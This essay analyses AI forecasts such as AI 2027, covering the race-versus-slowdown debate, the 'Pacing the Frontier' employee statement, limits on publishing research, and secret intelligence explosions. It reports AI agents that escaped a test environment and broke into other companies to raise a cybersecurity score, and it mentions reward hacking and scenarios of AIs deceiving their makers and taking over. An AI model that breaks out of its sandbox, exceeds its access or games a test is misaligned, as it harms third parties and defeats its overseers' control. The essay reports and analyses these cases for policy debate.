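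The critic also objected to how the story treats China. In both endings, the Chinese AI is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended, and only an American AI ever turns out to be safe. This makes safety and American victory look like the same goal. The critic thought that most readers took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, whatever its authors had intended.

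The authors had anticipated part of this criticism, writing in a note that they were "emphatically" not mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that they hoped the events they described would not happen. A defender added that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns. The critic replied that a person can leave a company over one serious disagreement and still share most of its assumptions.

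The defender had a better argument from the plot. In both endings China refuses to slow down and ends up with a misaligned AI, so the outcome depends on whether the American committee slows down, and America gains nothing by racing. Kokotajlo has also said that the story shows an incompetent government influenced by corporate lobbyists, not what a competent one would do. Fifteen months later, his team published its own recommendation in *AI 2040*.

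These replies answer the charge that the authors wanted a race, but a forecast can encourage one against its authors' wishes. The hopeful slowdown ending is meant to prevent this, but in it America can pause because it has far more computing power than China. Aschenbrenner argued for racing on the same grounds, that a lead gives time for safety. A reader might reasonably conclude from the ending that America should get well ahead before it pauses.

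A reader who found the hopeful ending implausible could draw a different lesson. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which one staff member wrote in April 2025, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". The writer noted that even the scenario's authors saw some chance that superintelligence was decades away. People would be much more likely to survive in that case, so the writer wanted them to push hard to slow AI down. The writer also no longer accepted that researchers had to rush ahead to learn what dangerous AI would be like, since they could already do useful safety work on existing models.

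Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the *AI 2027* scenario "speculative science fiction". Manuel, who reposted the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, encouraged people to share it with sceptics and newcomers to the subject. In 2020, Cotra had asked her readers not to spread her graphs widely. *AI 2027* was meant to reach the public, so its authors had more reason than Cotra to worry about what a casual reader would remember.

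The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. He mentioned the scenario in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The critic considered this a complete failure for *AI 2027* and thought officials would never choose a pause over beating China.

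Another commenter thought Vance's answer was a remarkable success, because American policymakers had wanted to beat China in every new technology for more than a decade and the vice president still did not dismiss a pause. His answer fits either interpretation, and we can't choose between them without knowing what he would have said if he had never read the scenario.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest public sign of caution came on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy akrolsmir made that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

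The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of ...", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

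The statement is about the same danger as the takeoff models and scenarios, but none of the seventy signatories who gave their reasons in public comments named *AI 2027* or any other published forecast. Many described their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of that work each month and had significantly sped up progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, now gave Claude instructions instead of writing code. Matthew Rahtz of Google had measured AI's abilities for three years and still found the recent pace a shock. Others wrote about competition between companies or countries, or about a recent security breach.

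Two signatories relied on other people's predictions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, and Dawn Song of Meta made a similar statement about recursive self-improvement. They may have meant the forecasters or their own colleagues. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond their control in two years or four.

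Only about 6% of the signatories left a comment, and people often forget where they got an idea, so the forecasts may have influenced more of them than the comments suggest. Some signatories knew the forecasting literature. Rohin Shah had summarised Cotra's draft in 2020. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had read *AI 2027* before it came out and liked it, according to one of its authors. But thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Ball said he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he did not know whether one would ever be necessary.

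When Anthropic endorsed the statement, it credited its own research on recursive self-improvement, published in June. This is modest evidence in favor of openness about measurements, but weaker than credit from someone else would be, since Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that its research mattered.

According to thezvi, the statement also made Kokotajlo substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, and he published new probabilities to show it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger of extinction, but he called its sentences about automated research "Solid!"

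### Forecasts and events

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the change of mood to a series of disclosures by the labs:

- On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.
- On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, with its call for the option of a coordinated pause.
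- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

The employees released their statement a week after the third disclosure. Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its own training. He also told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the statement. One signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, called the breach "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

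The timing makes the breach a better explanation than a scenario from 15 months earlier. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already asked for the option of a pause when the breach happened. David Krueger, who founded the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many things had made the signatories generally uneasy.

A forecast could also affect how people interpret an event. Someone who has read a story about AI agents deceiving their developers may see a breach as an early sign of losing control, while someone else sees an ordinary security failure. The MIRI staff member who reviewed *AI 2027* had expected most people to change their views only gradually unless something big happened. The reviewer thought the release of ChatGPT was such an event, but that most people concluded from it only that AI was probably important. The breach gave people a reason to think about control,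 and the forecasts may have prepared some of them to do so. None of the comments describes this happening, though people would find it hard to notice this kind of influence in themselves.

Calls for a slowdown grew in September. Amodei made one, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, Axios reported. OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution*, a machine-written summary of news reports, records that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the United Nations also warned that AI was nearing the ability to improve itself. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to pace development together. They cited the recent behaviour of AI models, which they called a "warning shot".

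When the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown, Trump played down their calls. He declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay there. If the lab heads could not change his mind, better wording in *AI 2027* probably would not have done so either.

### What a comparison would require

The effect of *AI 2027* is hard to measure because nobody can observe how 2025 and 2026 would have gone without it. Investment in AI rose after the scenario came out, but companies were also selling much more AI. Support for a slowdown also rose, but so did the number of alarming incidents. Critics and defenders can therefore each make a convincing case by citing only the evidence that suits them, whether that is the investment or the signatures in support of a slowdown.

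Comparing people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" with those who didn't would help only a little. If a survey found that most signatories had read *AI 2027* and most of their colleagues had not, it still wouldn't be clear whether the scenario made them worry or they read it because they were already worried. In a count that thezvi reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. But people who worry about AI may be more likely to take a job at Anthropic, so the differences between companies don't show much about what persuaded their staff.

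An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could recruit policy staff and randomly assign each person to read the race ending alone, both endings, or an unrelated text of similar length. They could then ask how much the government should spend on AI and whether the participants would support a pause if China had agreed to it, and if it had not. Comparing the groups' answers would show whether the slowdown ending has the effect its defenders hope for.

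Even a good experiment of this kind would measure opinions shortly after reading, not what happens when a rival government treats the scenario as a statement of American intentions. The average effect on readers may also matter very little. If a scenario makes 99 officials slightly more cautious but persuades one who controls a large budget to race, the experiment would still find that it made readers more cautious on average.

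Race talk began before the recent forecasts and continued among officials who rejected them, so it did not depend on them. The employees who explained their signatures could give reasons for a slowdown without mentioning a forecast. The forecasts could still have added to the race talk or to support for a slowdown, even if neither needed them.

### Stories in the training data

Forecasts may also influence AI systems directly, because developers train language models on text from the internet, which now includes detailed stories of AI systems that deceive their makers and take over. If a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, warnings about misaligned AI might help to make it misaligned. This worry is separate from racing and would apply even if every government and company responded to the forecasts perfectly.

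Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on their book's website, that if an AI becomes dangerous because people discuss whether it is dangerous, its developers have chosen an unworkable design, because someone on the internet will always say things the developers would rather keep out of the training data. They also think that any AI clever enough to be a serious threat could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve its goals if somebody shuts it down. They conclude that silence would do almost nothing about the danger from superintelligence and would leave people much less able to understand it and respond.

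Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Version 3 called itself "MechaHitler", people wrote about this online, and version 4 used the name too after processing their posts. They blame xAI's engineers, not the people who criticised the chatbot.

They are right about the blame, but their example also supports the worry, because it suggests that what people write about an AI can change how a later version behaves, at least when its developers are careless. A forecaster who expects developers to be careless still has to consider the effect of publishing, even if the developers would be at fault. The argument that a very capable AI would think of everything itself is also less reassuring about weaker systems, which might imitate a strategy they could not have invented. *AI 2027* describes such strategies in more detail than a general warning would.

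On the other hand, the scenario joined a large body of older fiction about rebellious machines, and developers can remove it from their training data far more easily than they can remove every film review and forum argument on the subject. To test whether the forecasts affect a model's behavior, a developer could train two small models on the same text, leave the forecasts out of one, and compare how often each model deceives its users. Researchers cannot run a similar experiment to measure how the forecasts affect policymakers in Washington.

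## What safety researchers still withhold, and what they ask labs to disclose

Safety researchers who publish dates, takeoff models and scenarios are still cautious about publishing methods, and some want governments to ban the publication of research that would make AI more capable. Many of them also fear that an AI company will start an intelligence explosion without telling anyone.

### From a private rule to a draft treaty

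MIRI's 2018 policy applied only to MIRI, but in November 2025 its Technical Governance Team proposed restrictions for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Limiting scale alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers train more capable AI on the same chips.

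The team wanted restrictions narrow enough to allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments could therefore check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes.

*Article VIII*, a draft treaty clause on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict any improvement in methods that makes the most advanced AI models more capable or efficient. It would also restrict work on better AI chips, training methods for consumer hardware, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which no country could fund, teach or publish.

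Takeoff models and scenarios would probably remain legal under this clause, since they don't improve anyone's training methods. MIRI's own 2018 research programme might have been illegal, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to the way developers train neural networks.

The notes to the clause cite American law on atomic secrets, including the "born secret" doctrine, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech, a question that a ban on publishing AI methods would also raise.

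It is also hard to say which research such a ban should cover. One reader of the MIRI team's proposal worried that a committee under pressure could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. A team member replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details. In 2018, Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which safety insights were dangerous to share. A treaty would give that decision to officials who know no more about the future than he did.

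The MIRI Technical Governance Team is much less cautious about publishing measurements. Its *MIRI TGT Blog* lists a post from December 2025, a month after the proposal, which estimates that "catch-up" algorithmic progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is roughly the rate at which developers learn to match an existing AI system with less computing power. A high rate strengthens the case for restricting research, but it might also encourage a company that has fallen behind.

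### A learning algorithm nobody has found

Researchers should withhold different things depending on which kind of AI they expect to be dangerous. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks human intelligence comes mainly from one powerful learning algorithm centred on the brain's cortex. In his year-end review, *My AGI safety research* (2025), he wrote that nobody knows how this algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar. He expects this to lead to a very fast takeoff and a single dominant superintelligence. He guessed that systems like today's language models would stop improving before they reached AGI, though he conceded that they hadn't stopped yet. They have improved a great deal since.

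If Byrnes is right, publishing an insight into the cortex could be far more dangerous than publishing another trick for training language models, which several labs would probably find soon anyway. The cortical algorithm is more like Szilárd's idea of a chain reaction before the discovery of fission, when secrecy could still make a difference because an essential piece was missing.

Byrnes instead publishes mostly on the reward function, the part of the program that determines what the AI finds rewarding. He hopes that future developers who have the algorithm will find a literature that tells them what reward function to write. Such work is useful mainly to people who already know how to build the system, so it is relatively safe to share.

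But he may have chosen it for reasons other than caution. He had spent much of 2024 on neuroscience and said he left because he sensed diminishing returns and thought alignment work mattered more. He even published excerpts from his neuroscience to-do list in case readers wanted to take up the questions.

### Self-improvement becomes an engineering subject

In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on recursive self-improvement in AI. Its organisers came from universities and companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Meta. Tencent and Meta also sponsored it. The workshop's website describes self-improvement as a "concrete systems problem" that now needs better methods and measurements.

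Before the workshop, the online magazine Foom asked whether researchers were paying enough attention to safety, in an article it shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the research "unconscionable" and said the field was treating it like an arcane mathematical puzzle. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could make the emphasis on safety clearer. But he thought self-improvement was at an early stage and wanted to encourage many approaches. He said research on its safety would be very welcome.

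Safety had a small place in the programme. The workshop's site lists alignment, security and safety as one of six themes, but the abstract on ICLR's site lists five themes and leaves it out. The workshop accepted 110 papers, and only a handful of the titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* are clearly about safety. One of those papers is about "reward hacking", in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

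Many of the other papers describe systems far more limited than Good's ultraintelligent machine, such as robots that learn from their own attempts or programs that get better at querying databases. A few concern automated AI research. Foom pointed out that the variety of methods makes their safety hard to assess as a group, and that researchers have largely not updated the older warnings to fit modern AI.

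In January 2026 the AI entrepreneur Richard Socher was raising hundreds of millions of dollars, at a valuation of about $4 billion, for a company that would build self-improving AI. "I can't share too much," he said, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). He publicised the goal but kept the method private, as a cautious safety researcher might, though probably for commercial reasons.

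Jeff Clune, who spoke at the workshop and co-founded the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, works on self-improving AI although he has lost sleep over the risks. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, and that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should be among them. He also says self-improving methods can help with safety, and cites his own work on programs that automatically search for a model's failures.

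Clune's last reason is the most concrete. The technology's inevitability would be a reason to make it safer, but it doesn't explain why he should help it arrive sooner. His essay also complicates Karnofsky's fear that people hear only half of the message. Clune had co-written a paper in *Science* about the extreme risks of AI, so he clearly understood the warning, and he decided to build the technology anyway.

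The workshop weakens the case for keeping small technical insights private. If a safety researcher withholds a modest improvement to AI agents, the same idea may still appear among a hundred published papers. The workshop does much less to weaken the case for withholding a very unusual insight, which others may not find for years.

### What 25 researchers said

Krueger also co-wrote the most detailed study of what AI researchers think about automating their own work, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). It reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025, each 40 to 60 minutes long. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Of the rest, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

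Twenty of the 25 identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen worried that it would amplify other dangers, and 17 that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. But 16 also expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two said automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion, which makes the group sound more convinced than it was.

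These figures do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% agreed to take part. They found participants through papers and workshops on related subjects, their own contacts, and other participants' suggestions, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already took the subject seriously. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions on several questions.

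The study is more useful for what participants said about their workplaces. Every participant from a leading company said that recursive self-improvement was discussed regularly there and that these discussions were encouraged. Academics talked about it less, and one said raising it could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". The argument for publishing forecasts depends on the leading labs already having been paying attention, and these accounts are good evidence that they were.

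But a professor from China, who had written about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, told the interviewers that people there thought it was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted useful products. This is only one person's impression, but if it is right, a persuasive forecast could still alert some capable developers to the possibility.

Participants discussed whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. Twelve participants mentioned competitive advantage as a reason to keep the models internal, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers'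 salaries, so a company could gain more by using a model than by selling it. The main reason to expect a release was the need for revenue. A start-up founder said that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue.

The participants disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecaster explained that a more concrete threshold is easier to apply but less closely related to the danger it is supposed to detect. Almost everybody favoured more transparency. Their suggestions included compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and more information about models used only internally.

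Summarizing the findings in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) says that participants "universally agreed" on giving the government and the public more visibility. The paper itself makes a narrower claim, that five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Field recommends that Congress question company leaders under oath, and that the government measure for itself how long a task AI can complete. He also wants the government to interview lab researchers regularly and anonymously, so that officials hear what the researchers expect separately from what their employers say in public.

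### The fear of a secret intelligence explosion

In 2019 Jessica Taylor criticised AI safety researchers for hiding their reasons from the public. By 2025 some safety researchers were making a similar complaint about AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo stated it most fully in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he published in April 2025, about two weeks after *AI 2027*. He had kept the essay in draft for a year.

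Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use their system to build more powerful ones. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether those systems were safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

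Kokotajlo thought the company would tell the president about the project, since a president who learned of it from a whistleblower might close it. A president who was already involved would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. He thought the most likely outcome was a superhuman AI that its makers wrongly believed was safe. If they did succeed in controlling the AI, they would have enough power to be tempted to abuse that power.

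Kokotajlo also said he used to think openness would cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or seizing power. He now thought rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a company announced. He expected China's government to find out anyway, and compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from Soviet spies.

This is close to the argument that publishing can no longer do much harm by drawing attention to the subject, because the subject already has that attention. It is also a rare written record of someone changing their view for that reason. But Kokotajlo was writing about companies' announcements of real systems. His reasoning applies to forecasts only if they, too, would leave rivals' plans unchanged, which he didn't discuss here.

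He wanted company leaders to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret. Once their models reached certain scores, companies would publish the results of their best internal systems and a "safety case", a document explaining why they believed they were not endangering the public. They would also let at least 10,000 outside researchers use those systems under heavy monitoring, and let employees criticise the safety case without asking permission. He still wanted to keep the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, away from terrorists.

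Another 2025 essay, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a company could plausibly keep an intelligence explosion secret, though this was somewhat unlikely. The main reason secrecy might work was that the company could replace much of its research staff with AI. Human employees talk to friends and change jobs, whereas a company can monitor everything an AI worker does, erase its memory and prevent it from leaving. A few senior researchers might direct thousands of AI workers, while the company moved other staff to unrelated projects to avoid a noticeable wave of departures.

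The author considered several obstacles to a secret project: satellites can see large data centres, investors want growing revenue, and foreign spies might discover the work. But outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a data centre was serving customers or running automated researchers. A company could also sell weaker models to fund the project, and OpenAI had raised $40 billion in March 2025. Even an employee who spoke out might have trouble convincing anyone, because the public had heard so many exaggerated claims about AI.

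One reader doubted that progress would jump suddenly enough to surprise everyone, and expected competition to make a small lead less valuable. The reader also thought that if only one or two companies were capable of recursive self-improvement, governments could watch them fairly easily. That is a good reason for optimism about oversight, if governments start watching before the intelligence explosion begins.

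Companies have since disclosed more than these essays might lead readers to expect, including Anthropic's figures on automated research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the security breach by AI agents, which Field says involved a model OpenAI used only internally. But the breach had affected other companies, so we can infer little from OpenAI's disclosure about what a lab would do if nobody outside had noticed.

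### Objections to disclosure

The strongest objection to Kokotajlo's plan is that it would help rival American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. One commenter thought his proposals would show competitors which research directions work, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the leading model's outputs. Kokotajlo had argued that people exaggerate such drawbacks, but his main evidence was about China.

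Another commenter replied that the important question was whether a company with a bigger lead would spend more on safety. If a company is six months ahead and would use half its lead for safety work, disclosure that cuts the lead to four months reduces that work from three months to two. Disclosure is still worthwhile if outside researchers contribute more than the lost month. If the company would have used none of its lead for safety, disclosure doesn't reduce its safety work at all. Kokotajlo expected outsiders to multiply the brainpower devoted to safety by 10 to 1,000, so even if most of their work were useless, they could probably make up for a lost month.

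The first commenter accepted that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it. The commenter also noted that a careful company might lose more than a reckless one if both had to share information, because the careful company's secrets were probably better protected.

Disclosure may not spread power as widely as Kokotajlo hoped. One reader argued that whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals holds the power, and that if the public found out, the American government would take over the choice. The reader also knew of no reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity. This objection seriously weakens the claim that openness would prevent a small group from taking control, but disclosure could still help outside researchers find a dangerous flaw in the system.

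### Guarding methods while demanding measurements

A researcher can, without contradiction, withhold technical insights and ask labs to disclose how fast their research is going. Of the five kinds of information a researcher can withhold, a measurement of research speed is most similar to a takeoff model, and the main risk of both is the attention they attract.

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" surged on social media after Anthropic published its figures in June 2026. Anyone who asks for more such figures has to believe that warning the public is worth drawing extra attention to the idea.

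Some measurements also reveal a little about methods. If a lab reports that its research suddenly became twice as fast, rivals learn that there is something to look for. The lab could reduce this risk by publishing overall figures and giving the explanation only to inspectors. Methods are harder to keep secret when outsiders have access to the models themselves, because competitors can learn from a model's answers.

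In 2018, MIRI asked outsiders to trust that it had good reasons for secrecy, and AI companies could now make the same request. But the public has a better claim to know about an intelligence explosion than about the ideas MIRI withheld, because a company hiding one would be hiding something it was doing that could endanger people who never agreed to it.

Inspectors could learn about both the ideas and the activity without publishing either. The draft treaty clause in If Anyone Builds It would require governments to make controlled research available to an international body for review. Chan and colleagues also asked governments to monitor automated research. But a confidential report to the White House would not address Kokotajlo's fear that the president and the company would keep it secret together. To prevent that, some inspectors would have to answer to someone other than the president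 or the company, and be free to warn the public.
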